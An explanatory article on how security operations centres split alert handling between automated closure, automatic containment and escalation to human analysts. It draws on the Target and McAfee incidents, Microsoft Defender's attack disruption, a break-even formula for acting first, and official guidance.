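# Dividing cyber incident response between automation and human analysts

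## How security alerts are handled, and why the work is divided

Cyber incident response is the work of detecting an attack on an organisation's computers, stopping it and repairing the damage. In larger organisations, this is the job of a security operations centre (SOC), a team that monitors the organisation's systems and examines alerts from security tools. An alert flags activity that may be an attack, though most of this activity turns out to be harmless. In many SOCs, software now handles some alerts itself, dismissing them or cutting off an account before anyone has looked. Each SOC therefore has to decide which alerts to leave to software and which to give to an analyst.

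### One alert from detection to recovery

Suppose an employee in an accounts department signs in at her desk in Utrecht one morning. At 14:10, someone signs in to her account with the right password, but from another continent and an unfamiliar device. The sign-in service logs this, as it does every sign-in.

*Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) divides what happens next into detection, analysis and response. Detection here depends on a security information and event management system (SIEM), which collects logs from across the organisation, puts them into a common format and runs rules over them. One rule might look for two sign-ins from places too far apart for anyone to have travelled in the time between them. The 14:10 entry matches this rule, so the SIEM raises an alert.

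The next step is triage, which means deciding whether the alert is harmless, a real attack or in need of investigation. Many SOCs give triage to junior "tier 1" analysts, who pass whatever they cannot rule out to more experienced colleagues in tiers 2 and 3. Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023), in *‘Give Me Structure’*, sorted the evidence that tier 1 analysts use into four kinds: whether the alert is relevant to the organisation, whether other alerts surround it, what the affected machine normally does, and whether anything indicates that the attack succeeded. They studied network alerts, but the same kinds of evidence apply reasonably well to others. For the strange sign-in, an analyst would check whether the same address has tried other accounts, and whether the company's own virtual private network (VPN) sends traffic through that country, which would explain the sign-in. She would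 also check what the account did afterwards. In this case it created a rule that forwards all mail to an outside address, which has no obvious innocent explanation.

A tier 2 analyst now investigates using endpoint detection and response (EDR), software on each laptop and server that records which programs run and can disconnect the machine from the network. The record for the employee's laptop shows that at 14:02 she pasted a command from a web page that pretended to check whether she was human. The command installed an infostealer, a program that collects saved passwords and browser session data. The eight-minute gap between infection and sign-in matches the average that the security company Elastic found across 27 confirmed infostealer cases, according to Help Net Security's *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in* (2026).

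Containment stops the attack from spreading. The analyst disables the account, ends its open sessions and isolates the laptop. Changing the password alone would not be enough, because stolen session data can let an attacker into an account without it. Many SOCs run such steps from a security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platform. The platform follows a playbook, a written or programmed sequence of steps for one kind of alert, and sends the commands to the other tools. During recovery, the team removes the infostealer, deletes the forwarding rule, issues new credentials and gives the employee her access back. Afterwards it reviews the case and, ideally, corrects the playbook.

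### Three outcomes, and how to count the errors

Software can step into this sequence as soon as the alert exists, and it has three outcomes available. In automatic closure it dismisses the alert as harmless and no person sees it, perhaps because the foreign address belongs to the company's VPN. In automatic action it carries out a response without prior human approval, for instance by disabling the account at 14:11. In escalation it passes the case to an analyst for a decision. (Analysts use the same word when a junior colleague hands a case to a senior one; papers on machine learning call the software's version deferral.)

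A playbook can combine these outcomes, for example by disabling the account at once and then escalating the decision on whether to restore it. It can also have an intermediate level of autonomy, such as acting unless an analyst objects within a few minutes.

Automatic closure can dismiss a real attack, automatic action can disrupt a legitimate user or machine (false containment), and escalation can waste an analyst's time. How often each error happens depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all alerts that are real attacks, which has nothing to do with the quality of the software. The base rate can be tiny. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large SOC in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack.

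Take 100,000 alerts at that base rate, and an invented detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless alerts.

| | Real attack | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as an attack | 9 | 1,000 | 1,009 |
| Treated as harmless | 1 | 98,990 | 98,991 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

The false negative rate is the fraction of real attacks that the system wrongly treats as harmless, here 1 in 10. Precision is the fraction of flagged alerts that are real attacks, here 9 in 1,009, or about 0.9%. The detector therefore classifies about 99% of all alerts correctly, yet more than 99% of the alerts it flags are false alarms. If the base rate rose to 1% and the detector stayed the same, precision would rise to about 48%. Ndichu and colleagues credit Axelsson with formally describing this problem some two decades ago as the base-rate fallacy, and they regard it as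 still a main cause of alert fatigue.

The table also shows why one accuracy figure cannot justify all three outcomes. If the software contained everything it flagged, it would cut off 1,000 legitimate users or machines to stop 9 attacks, which no business would accept. If it escalated the same 1,009 alerts, and each took an analyst ten minutes, the work would fill 21 eight-hour shifts. If it closed the remaining 98,991, only one of them would be an attack, but that is a tenth of all the attacks. The fraction of closed alerts that are attacks is called the false omission rate, and it matters most when a team audits its closed alerts. Software that closed every alert would be right 99.99% of the time but miss every attack.

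### The pressure of volume and speed

Some of the pressure to automate comes from the volume of data. CrowdStrike sells security software and a monitoring service, and its *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) gives figures for its own threat hunters. Automated analysis narrows 7 trillion recorded events a day to more than 14 million leads a day, and the team sends customers about 36,000 notifications a year, or roughly one for every 140,000 leads. These figures cover all of the service's customers, and a lead is a weaker signal than an alert, so no ordinary SOC faces a queue that large. Still, no team could review that many leads by hand. AI agents are also adding to the volume. CrowdStrike found that they now trigger leads at 2.5 times the rate of human users, and much of that activity is presumably companies' own agents doing their jobs.

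Hiring more analysts is expensive. Habibzadeh and colleagues cite estimates that labour already takes 80% of SOC budgets and that the world is short of between 1.8 and 4 million security workers. According to Ndichu and colleagues, overloaded analysts write blanket rules that suppress whole classes of alert, or skim for the alerts that a tool has marked as severe. Blanket rules also close alerts automatically, but without any test of what they discard, so a SOC that has never decided to automate may already be doing it badly.

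Even a team with no backlog could be too slow to stop an attacker who finishes in ten minutes. The usual measure of an attacker's speed has been breakout time, the interval between an intruder's first access and the move to a second system on the same network. CrowdStrike (2026), in its Global Threat Report, put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes, down from 48 the year before, and the fastest at 27 seconds. *Speed Wins When Identity Fails* (Feminella and Keyes, 2026) reports a similar average of 34 minutes from ReliaQuest, a competitor of CrowdStrike, with a fastest breakout of 4 minutes and a fastest data theft of 6 minutes.

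ReliaQuest and CrowdStrike both sell defences against the fast attacks they measure. ReliaQuest's press release *Threat actors achieve lateral movement in as little as 4 minutes* (2026) follows its figure for attackers' speed directly with the claim that automation can contain a threat within 4 minutes, against up to 16 hours by hand. The figures may still be right, and it is mildly reassuring that two rivals with different customers reported averages within five minutes of each other. But the averages cover only selected incidents. Expansión's *Los ciberdelincuentes ya usan IA y pueden requerir solo 27 segundos* (2026) pointed out that CrowdStrike's average includes only incidents in which the company saw the intruder move to another system, so it excludes intrusions that stalled on the first machine. The same article noted that CrowdStrike had not attributed the 27-second case to AI.

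Breakout time is already going out of use as a measure. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike itself is moving away from it, because AI agents now run about 1,500 commands an hour during intrusions, while a person at a keyboard runs dozens. In a campaign against Argentine healthcare organisations, an agent switched to a new line of attack 29 seconds after defences blocked its first attempt. CrowdStrike used to tell defenders to detect an intrusion in one minute, investigate it in ten and remedy it in sixty. Adam Meyers, who runs its operations against attackers, now calls that rule "kind of dead". Breakout time also misses attacks like the one on the employee in Utrecht, because an intruder with a valid account may not need to reach a second machine. CrowdStrike's threat hunters saw one criminal group go from taking over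 an account to stealing data in under five minutes.

Human response can be very slow by comparison, even when detection is quick. In September 2026, attackers broke into the ticketing system of the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer-run nonprofit, and AI agents carried out most of the attack. Columbus reports that detection took 19 minutes, the first response took 19 hours, and containment took another nine hours. Almost all of the delay came after detection, though a SOC with a night shift would surely have done better than the volunteers, who had to assemble in person.

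Not every attack moves quickly. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that in the cases Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigated in 2025, intruders had been inside for a median of 14 days before anyone noticed, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who had got themselves hired as IT workers. Other steps happen much faster. Criminals who specialise in breaking in often hand their access to a second group, and the median time before the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. This is a different measure from breakout time. When the intruder is a patient spy, taking a few minutes for an analyst to review an alert does little harm, and the danger is that nobody looks at it at all.

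A long queue is a reason to close routine malware alerts automatically, but a team that automates only to shorten its queue could close alerts that need a fast response. A minor infection may be the first step of a ransomware attack, and the 22-second hand-off leaves little time to react. Kutscher advises defenders to treat routine malware alerts as high-priority warnings.

### Target in 2013 and McAfee in 2010

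The breach at Target, the American retail chain, is the standard example of security alerts that people received but did not act on. The fullest official account is the Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), which the committee's majority staff compiled from press reports and outside analyses before Target had finished its own investigation. Attackers got in with credentials stolen from a refrigeration contractor. On 30 November they installed malware on a Target server to carry stolen card data out of the network, and they updated it twice around midnight on 2 December. A FireEye detection system reportedly raised an urgent alert at each installation, and Symantec's antivirus software had flagged the same server a few days earlier. The security team did not act, and data began to leave on 2 December, about two days after the first FireEye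 alert. Target executives testified that they learned of the breach on 12 December, from the Department of Justice. The attackers stole data from about 40 million card accounts and the personal details of up to 70 million people.

FireEye's product could also delete malware automatically, but Target's team had turned that function off, according to a Bloomberg article that cited two people who had audited the system after the breach. Dissent (2014), in *Target ignored its own warning system*, quotes a Reuters follow-up in which two experts found this unremarkable. They said the vast majority of FireEye's customers disabled automatic deletion because it wrongly flagged legitimate data and could halt a company's email and web traffic. The alert carried the generic name "malware.binary", and the Senate staff thought analysts might have taken it for another false positive. Low precision may therefore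 have given the team a reason both to turn off automatic deletion and to disregard the remaining alerts. Later retellings overstate how certain it is that deletion would have saved Target, since it would have removed the files but left the attackers inside, free to try again.

What those customers feared had happened on a large scale three years earlier. On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee sent out a routine update, numbered 5958, that caused its software to mistake svchost.exe, a genuine Windows file, for a virus and quarantine it. Windows needs this file to run many of its background services. *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), a notice from US-CERT, the American government's computer emergency team, confirms the false detection on machines running Windows XP Service Pack 3. Bruneau (2010), in *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, written the same day for the SANS Internet Storm Center,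 a volunteer-run warning service, describes computers that restarted repeatedly and lost all network access.

The Independent's *Rogue McAfee update paralyzes PCs worldwide* (2010) cites local reports that a faulty update affected 8,000 of 25,000 computers in the University of Michigan's health system and medical school, and 2,500 of 6,000 at a hospital in Syracuse, New York. McAfee said the update affected less than half of one percent of its customers. Both can be true, because the update repeated a single misjudgement on every machine with the same configuration, and a small share of customers took nearly all of the damage. An analyst who misjudges a file harms one machine and probably hesitates before taking the same action on a second.

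The action also disconnected computers from the network. McAfee's central management tool had spread the update quickly, but Bruneau explains that it could not withdraw the update from the disconnected computers. Staff mostly had to visit each machine, start it in safe mode and copy the missing file back by hand. One administrator commented under the notice that his organisation sent every update to a small test group first, and that this had served it well.

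### Escalation and assistance

Much of the research that people cite in favour of dividing the work is about assistance, in which software gathers evidence, summarises an alert or suggests a verdict, but a person still decides every case. Dividing the work means escalation, in which software settles some cases alone and a person sees only the remainder. Ndichu and colleagues separate the two in their survey, putting filters that remove alerts before they reach the analysts' queue in one category and language models that support analysts' work in another. Product announcements and news stories often combine them under a heading such as "AI in the SOC".

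Kersten and colleagues tested a low-tech form of assistance. They worked with a commercial SOC in Eindhoven to write a four-stage procedure for examining network alerts, then had ten of its tier 1 analysts classify 80 alerts each, some with the procedure and some without. Analysts who followed it were 2.5 times more likely to reach an accurate assessment, judged against a more senior analyst's verdicts. The effect is large, but it comes from ten people in one workplace. The experiment can't show which alerts a SOC could safely close unseen, because a person looked at every alert in both groups. The same limit applies to any study in which an AI assistant makes analysts faster or more accurate. When an alert is closed automatically, no analyst is there to catch a mistake, so judging whether automatic closure is safe requires knowing how many attacks are among the alerts nobody opened, and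 an assistance study has no unopened alerts.

Practitioners favour a similar division. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations who worked in SOCs and had used large language models. Most valued the models for repetitive work such as writing reports, and a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detection and incident analysis. The interviews ran from January 2025 to April 2026, and the models improved a great deal in that time, so their views on what the models can do may be out of date. As the interviewees delegated more, they became less concerned about false alarms and more concerned about attacks missed because an analyst trusted the output. Requiring an analyst to approve every decision does not prevent this if the analyst approves suggestions without checking them.

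## Deciding which responses may run without approval

An analyst who must approve every action may soon approve them all without looking, so a SOC should require approval only for actions where a mistake would do real harm. It can list most of these actions in advance, because the team can work out what would happen if, for example, software wrongly disabled the finance director's account, even though it can't predict which suspicious sign-ins will be attacks.

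### Sorting the actions

Whether an action may run without approval depends mainly on how easily the team can undo it, how many people it affects, how important the machine or account is, and how much an attacker gains from a delay. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the American standards institute NIST, suggests similar factors for ranking incidents, including asset criticality and recoverability. NIST also advises considering how long a containment measure will stay in place. An emergency workaround that the team must remove within hours is a smaller commitment than one that can stay for two weeks.

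| Action | Undoing a mistake | Who suffers from a mistake | What delay gives an attacker | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add information to a case, such as who owns an address | Nothing to undo | Nobody | Very little | Run unattended |
| Quarantine a suspicious email | Release it | Its recipients | A chance that someone opens it | Run unattended |
| End an account's open sessions | The user signs in again | One person, briefly | Further use of a stolen session | Run unattended |
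| Isolate a laptop | Release it | One person, who cannot work | Time to steal passwords and spread | Run unattended, even on modest evidence |
| Block an outside address | Remove the rule | Possibly everyone behind a shared address | Varies widely | Run unattended, except for protected addresses |
| Disable an administrator's account | Re-enable it and repair failed jobs | Staff and systems that depend on it | Control of many machines | Ask first, unless the evidence is strong |
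| Shut down a production server | Restart it and check the data | Every user of the service | The server's data, or its destruction | Ask first |

These defaults suit an ordinary office business. A hospital would probably want a person to approve the isolation of any computer on a ward.

The time it takes to reverse an action can understate the harm the action does. Re-enabling an account takes seconds once someone has noticed the mistake, but by then the employee may have lost a morning's work or missed a payment deadline. An action can also remove the means of reversing it, as when McAfee's faulty update in 2010 cut computers off from the network that administrators needed to repair them. Even when an attack is real, shutting down a server erases the contents of its memory, which investigators may need.

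### The break-even for acting first

For the actions in the middle of the table, software can contain immediately and let an analyst review afterwards, or it can wait for the analyst. Let p be the probability that the alert is a real attack, D the extra loss from waiting if it is, and F the loss from containment if it is not. The work of reviewing the case doesn't affect the choice, because an analyst does it either way. Neither does most of the disruption from containing a real attack, because the analyst would have contained it anyway.

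Delay does damage only if the attack is real, so the expected loss from waiting is p × D. Immediate containment is a mistake only if the alert is harmless, so the expected loss from acting is (1 − p) × F. Acting is the cheaper choice when

p × D > (1 − p) × F.

Adding p × F to both sides gives p × (F + D) > F, so the software should act when

p > F / (F + D).

Suppose that wrongly isolating a laptop costs $200 in lost work and help desk time, and that leaving a real intruder on it until an analyst is free costs $20,000. The threshold is 200 / 20,200, or about 1%. For a production database, suppose false containment costs $100,000 in lost business and delay costs $200,000. The threshold is 100,000 / 300,000, or 33%. If the chance of a real attack is 20%, the software should isolate the laptop at once but alert an analyst about the database. The database needs stronger evidence, even though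 an attack on it would do ten times the damage, because containing it by mistake costs 500 times as much.

These amounts are invented, and a real SOC would have to guess its own. Errors in the guess matter less for the laptop. If D were ten times smaller, the laptop's threshold would rise to only 9%, and if D were ten times larger, it would fall to 0.1%. The same changes would move the database's threshold to 83% or 5%. A team with limited time for estimating costs should therefore spend it on its servers.

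D also depends on how soon an analyst would look. If someone on shift would open the laptop case within three minutes, D might be only $1,000, and the threshold would rise to 17%. At four in the morning with nobody on duty, D could be far more than $20,000. It is reasonable for a playbook to ask for approval during the day and act alone at night. (Automatic closure adds a third choice, which needs a fuller cost rule.)

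The formula is weakest when mistakes come in batches. Suppose the 9 real attacks and 1,000 harmless alerts flagged by the invented detector each involved a different laptop. By the formula, isolating all of them would almost break even, saving $180,000 and costing $200,000 in false containment. But no help desk could release 1,000 laptops in a day at $200 each, and most employees would lose far more than a few hours. Capping how many machines a playbook may contain in an hour, and requiring it to escalate once it reaches the cap, limits the damage from a rule that misfires on many machines at once.

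### Microsoft's automatic attack disruption

Automatic attack disruption, a feature of Microsoft's security suite Defender, is one of the better documented examples of automatic action. Defender first correlates signals from laptops, accounts, email and cloud applications into a single incident. This helps in cases like the stolen account in Utrecht, where a pasted command, a sign-in from another continent and a new forwarding rule are each fairly weak evidence but are hard to explain innocently together. Defender then identifies the machines and accounts that the attacker controls, and finally contains them.

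Defender's containment actions vary in how much they interrupt. Defender can disable an account in the company's directory, which locks its owner out everywhere, or "contain" the user, which leaves the account enabled but makes protected machines refuse its connections. It can also block traffic to and from a suspicious device. The newest action, still in preview, isolates a compromised device from nearly all of the network but keeps its connection to Microsoft's security services, so an analyst can investigate and release it remotely. Microsoft currently supports automatic isolation only for workstations, which is consistent with the break-even being much lower for a laptop than for a server.

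Microsoft states that it keeps confidence for containment actions at 99% or higher, where confidence means the precision of its detectors on production data. No more than about one containment in a hundred should therefore be a mistake. The figure depends on Microsoft's own classification of which incidents were real, which combines machine learning, correlation and expert review. The figure also does not measure how many attacks the detectors miss.

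Before releasing a detector widely, Microsoft runs it in audit mode (its name for shadow mode), where the detector works on live data but its decisions have no effect. Microsoft then releases the detector gradually and keeps checking its precision. Customers can exclude particular accounts, devices and addresses from containment, though Microsoft advises against it. That advice is right for most laptops. An exclusion may be sensible for a machine if containing it by mistake would do more harm than an attack, although attackers are also interested in such machines.

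Analysts can undo every automatic action, and isolation expires automatically after a period that Microsoft's overview does not specify. An expiry time limits the disruption from a mistaken isolation, but it could also return a machine to the network with the intruder still on it. The isolation period therefore has to be longer than the slowest review the SOC expects, including over a holiday weekend.

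A SOC could overlook two details in Microsoft's configuration instructions. Defender gives each group of devices an automation level, and the level called "Semi" still lets attack disruption run without approval. An administrator who wants to exempt a group has to set it to no automated response. Other automation can also interfere with Defender's actions. For example, a script that regularly checks that every current employee has a working account might re-enable an account that Defender had just disabled.

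Microsoft illustrates device isolation with a case from QNET, a direct-selling company with a small SOC. A user opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows program to fetch more code from the attacker's server. Two detection engines raised alerts at 09:23:20. Defender selected isolation at 09:25:02, started the playbook 14 seconds later and finished at 09:25:28. The process took 128 seconds from detection to isolation, mostly spent correlating the alerts and choosing an action. No analyst took part, and Microsoft reports no further malicious activity.

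The QNET case is a single success that the vendor chose to publish. The 128 seconds were counted from detection, after code from the attacker's server had already run, so the attacker had longer than that on the machine. Microsoft plausibly argues that waiting for a person could have let the attacker steal credentials, but the case cannot show what a prompt analyst would have achieved. Still, 128 seconds is much shorter than the average breakout time of about half an hour that CrowdStrike and ReliaQuest reported, though it would have been too slow for CrowdStrike's fastest case, which took 27 seconds.

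### Why a vendor demands 99%

If 99% were the break-even point, false containment would have to cost 99 times as much as delay. With D at $20,000, wrongly isolating one employee's laptop would have to cost nearly $2 million. Microsoft presumably doesn't believe that, and a vendor has several other reasons to choose a high figure.

Part of the gap arises because the break-even applies to the probability in a single case, while precision is an average over all the cases a detector acts on. Suppose a detector makes 1,000 containments. Of these, 950 involve obvious ransomware and are all correct, while the other 50 involve unusual administrative tools and include 10 mistakes. The detector's precision is 99% overall but only 80% for the administrative tools. A company whose administrators use such tools every day could therefore see many more than one mistake per hundred containments.

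Because of the same averaging, a detector that acted on every case above 1% would have an average precision above 1%, perhaps well above it if many cases were clear-cut. The gap between the formula and Microsoft's floor is therefore smaller than the figures of 1% and 99% suggest, although it is surely still large.

A vendor also has to choose one standard for all its customers without knowing how much harm a mistaken response or a missed attack would do to each. The same detector may act on a receptionist's laptop in one company and on the only computer that runs the production line in another. An error in the detector could affect thousands of customers on the same morning, as the McAfee update did. Customers will blame the vendor for an outage its software caused, but may blame a missed attack on the attacker or their own staff.

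Customers can also switch off automatic containment, as most of FireEye's reportedly did with automatic deletion. A company that does so after a bad week loses the benefit in every later attack. F should include that loss, but the $200 figure for a laptop does not. Caution is also warranted because an attacker who can easily trigger containment can use it to disrupt the business.

These are good reasons for a vendor's default to be strict, but they apply less to a SOC that knows its own machines. If the evidence suggests a 50% chance that a laptop is infected, isolating it has an expected cost of $100, compared with $10,000 for waiting. A team that relies only on the vendor's automatic action will wait in such cases. It could write its own playbooks to automate cheap actions in these cases, such as ending sessions or isolating ordinary laptops, and leave other actions to analysts.

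### Autonomy levels and the CyberAlly exercise

Researchers often describe this choice as a question of how much autonomy to give the software. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy, modelled on the levels of automation for cars.

| Level | What the software does | What analysts do |
|---|---|---|
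| 0 | Nothing beyond collecting logs | Examine alerts and respond by hand |
| 1 | Scores alerts and recommends actions | Make every decision |
| 2 | Prepares responses and carries out routine ones | Approve critical actions, such as isolating a server |
| 3 | Removes phishing emails, blocks addresses and isolates machines | Supervise, and take the uncertain or novel cases |
| 4 | Handles incidents through to recovery and updates its own detection | Audit decisions and set policy |

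Microsoft's attack disruption is closest to level 3 for the attacks it covers. One SOC can sensibly use several levels at once, as Mohsin and colleagues intend. In their examples, software blocks a known malicious address almost on its own, while analysts lead the investigation of a previously unknown vulnerability.

They also give a formula for the right level of autonomy. Autonomy A is 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T), where C is the task's complexity, R its risk and T the analysts' trust in the system, all between 0 and 1, and the two λs are weights. Trust combines the system's explainability, track record and uncertainty. For a task with complexity 0.4, risk 0.8 and both weights set to 0.5, trust of 0.5 gives autonomy of 0.7, which is level 3. If trust rises to 0.9, autonomy rises to 0.94 and the task moves to level 4.

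This formula usefully expresses the idea that autonomy should grow with a system's record, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular action should wait for approval. It has no term for the harm caused by delay. Higher risk always lowers autonomy, yet with fast ransomware much of the risk comes from waiting, which is a reason to raise autonomy. The formula would also let an excellent record and clear explanations make up for a system's low confidence in the current case, whereas the break-even calculation requires p for the individual alert.

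Mohsin and colleagues tried their framework in simulated cyber exercises. Their assistant, CyberAlly, was based on OpenAI's GPT language models and connected to the SOC's tools and a database describing the network. In each exercise, 4 attackers faced 10 defenders over a simulated port with 55 virtual machines. The attackers tried to falsify readings from depth sensors in the shipping channel, disrupt a conveyor belt that loads iron ore, and interfere with how an autonomous train ran and unloaded.

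With CyberAlly, false positives fell from 70% to 35%, investigation time from three hours to one, and average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes. The share of tickets opened automatically rose from 10% to 75%. Analysts checked everything at first and gave CyberAlly more autonomy as it proved accurate. By the end it could isolate machines under set conditions, and analysts sometimes had to reverse its unintended blocks.

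Those are large improvements, but it is hard to know how much of them came from CyberAlly. Mohsin and colleagues do not explain where the "before" figures came from or describe a comparison team that defended the same port without the assistant. CyberAlly had also trained on two years of simulated incidents and on data from five exercises of the same kind, so it was far better prepared for this setting than a newly installed product would be for a real company. They also did not count false containments. Handing over control is easier in a simulation, where wrongly isolating a controller stops no real ships.

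CyberAlly's level of autonomy also varied during the exercise. It worked mostly at level 2, with human approval for major actions, and moved towards level 3 for low-risk ones. The shorter response times might therefore have come from faster investigation, while a person still approved each important step. The exercise is better evidence that automation can assist analysts than that it can respond unattended.

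### Fixed rules for approval

A different approach uses fixed rules instead of the language model to decide which responses need approval. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (Huynh, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built for schools and universities. Many users at these institutions share one network address, so blocking it could cut off a whole computer laboratory.

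The system uses rules to sort each alert by severity. For a high-risk alert, it can contain the threat immediately if the current policy and safety checks allow it. For a medium-risk alert, it waits for an administrator's approval. For a low-risk alert, it only puts the source on a watchlist, though repeated activity can raise the severity. A language model writes advice for the administrator but cannot change the severity, choose a playbook or modify the firewall.

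The system checks a list of protected addresses when an alert arrives and again immediately before it acts. The second check catches any address an administrator has added in between, perhaps after realising that it belongs to the examination server. Blocks expire after a set time, and administrators can roll them back. If the system crashes during an action, it compares its records with the firewall when it restarts. If it cannot determine whether the block was applied, it holds the case for a person instead of repeating the action.

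Huynh and colleagues ran 96 tests, including 12 on protected addresses and safety checks, and the system behaved as designed in all of them. Adding the language model made the analysis worse. Fixed rules with stored guidance met every automatic quality criterion in all 30 runs, while the version with the model met them in 18 and took about 38 seconds longer on average. The model was very small, with 1.5 billion parameters, and ran on an ordinary computer, so this is weak evidence about what current large models could do. It does show that a playbook for familiar alerts may not need a model.

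Huynh and colleagues ran all the tests on simulated alerts in a laboratory and chose the severity thresholds themselves instead of deriving them from real traffic. They did not measure false containment. Passing the tests means the system follows its rules, but it remains unknown whether those rules would block the right people.

Severity is also only a partial substitute for the break-even. Microsoft's floor depends on how certain the detection is, while these rules depend mainly on how serious the alert looks. The rules may therefore trigger containment on weak evidence because an alert looks serious, or delay the response to a certain infection because the alert is rated medium-risk. The delay can be substantial. When eight medium-risk alerts arrived together, the one language model handled them in turn, and one alert queued for nearly two minutes before its analysis began. A better design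 would probably show the administrator the alert immediately and add the model's advice when it was ready.

### Official guidance on unattended response

Government agencies accept automatic containment but attach conditions. NIST suggests that organisations consider letting security tools perform some containment actions automatically, such as quarantining malware, moving a compromised machine to an isolated network or halting an infected container. It also suggests considering whether internet and cloud providers should automatically act on the organisation's behalf against certain attacks, such as floods of traffic. NIST classes this automation as a "consideration", which is weaker than its "recommendation" that staff should be able to choose and carry out containment by hand, either instead of the automated measures or in addition to them.

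NIST notes another reason to delay containment, which the break-even leaves out. Sometimes a team wants to watch an intruder for a while to learn how far the intrusion extends. But NIST warns that the intruder could use the time to compromise other systems, and it advises asking the legal department before diverting an intruder into a monitored environment.

The most detailed official advice on playbooks is the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025). CISA, the American cyber security agency, describes it in *Guidance for SIEM and SOAR Implementation* as joint work with the Australian centre and other partners. The agencies warn that a badly configured SOAR platform may mistake normal behaviour for an attack, isolate the user or system and disrupt services. They advise having security staff choose what to automate, engineers build it, developers check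 its effect on the organisation's own software, and lawyers or compliance staff look for legal risks. In the version for executives, the Australian Cyber Security Centre adds that automated actions must not get in the way of human responders.

The agencies consider SOAR platforms usually unsuitable for organisations that have no SIEM, have only just set one up or lack an experienced security team. They want accurate alerts first, which fits the break-even, because a playbook cannot apply a threshold to p without a rough estimate of p. Learning what normal activity looks like takes at least several weeks, and if an intruder is already inside during that time, their activity may be included in the baseline. The organisations least ready to automate containment are often those with nobody on duty at night, where waiting does the most harm. For them, buying a monitoring service or using a vendor's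 strict built-in containment may be more realistic than writing playbooks.

The European Union's AI Act places few special demands on AI tools for cyber incident response. The Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component of critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply. High-risk systems must allow for human oversight. But according to the Act's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, on ai-act-law.eu, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the European Commission's draft guidelines, explains that a safety component must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity. This high-risk category also covers only operators that governments have designated as critical entities, and its duties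 now start on 2 December 2027, more than a year later than planned.

The exemption is less clear for software that acts on its own near physical equipment. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists cybersecurity monitoring of an electricity grid as outside the high-risk category, but the system in its example only alerts staff and runs separately from the equipment that controls the grid. The same page lists AI that detects anomalies in grid data to support shutdown decisions as high-risk. During the simulated train attack, CyberAlly isolated industrial controllers after detecting abnormal commands. A real product that did this on a railway or power grid might still have a purely cybersecurity purpose, but its operator would be wise to get legal advice before relying on the exemption.

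## Setting the thresholds for closing, acting and escalating

A SOC that lets software isolate laptops without approval still has to specify how much evidence the software needs. The SOC does this with an escalation criterion, which determines whether the software closes an alert, acts on it or escalates it to an analyst. Some criteria are fixed rules about the machine or the kind of alert, while others compare a score with a threshold.

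### Fixed criteria

The simplest criterion is the asset involved. A team might escalate every alert on the server that checks passwords for the whole company, even if it looks harmless, because an intruder there could reach almost every other machine. The same reasoning applies to users. The SOC at Elastic, a SIEM vendor, checks whether the user in an alert joined in the last 90 days, will leave in the next 90, or works in a higher-risk area, such as the help desk.

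A team can also set thresholds by the type of alert and its record of false positives. Elastic gives the example of a detection rule that fired 50 times and produced 48 false positives. Up to one in 25 of those alerts was real, so this record alone is a poor reason to close the next one unseen. Even 50 false positives out of 50 would be weak evidence that automatic closure is safe, since a rule whose alerts are real 5% of the time has about an 8% chance of producing that result. A record justifies automatic closure only if it is long, or if the team knows exactly what causes the false positives.

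Novelty is a reason to escalate an alert, such as one of the first from a new detection rule or from software the company installed last week, because past cases are little help in judging an alert unlike any of them. Conflicting evidence is another reason. In the Utrecht case, the correct password pointed to the employee, but the unfamiliar device pointed to an attacker. A score that combines the two might fall in the middle, as it would for an alert with hardly any evidence. Elastic's investigating agent therefore has to report whether the current alert matches or contradicts the pattern in earlier cases.

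Fixed criteria are easy to explain and to check before use, but they ignore how strong the evidence is. For example, a rule that escalates every alert on important servers keeps escalating the same harmless alerts from a nightly backup.

### Elastic's pipeline

The pipeline that Elastic described in a 2026 account of its SOC combines fixed criteria with AI agents. When engineers write a detection rule, they tag it with the checks that could expose a false alarm. Each alert from that rule starts a workflow that runs those checks as database queries. If the alert involves an internet address, the workflow runs up to 16 queries to check whether the address belongs to the company's known infrastructure. One looks for a low-risk sign-in from the same address in the past 24 hours that used a phishing-resistant login method. If any query finds a match, the workflow closes the alert without review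 by an AI model or a person.

Elastic prefers queries where they suffice, because they are fast, add no model costs and give the same answer every time. But one match is enough to close an alert, so adding queries can only increase the number of closures, including mistaken ones. The sign-in query would probably not have closed the Utrecht alert, because the sign-in came from an address on another continent. It might have if the attacker had relayed the sign-in through the employee's own infected laptop.

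For the remaining alerts, the workflow collects background from more than 20 data sources and gives it to an AI agent. The agent must return a verdict of true or false positive, an assessment (malicious, suspicious, unknown or benign) and a confidence of high or low. The workflow closes the alert only if the verdict is false positive and the confidence is high. Otherwise it creates a case, specialised agents investigate further, and a final agent writes up a verdict before an analyst reads the case.

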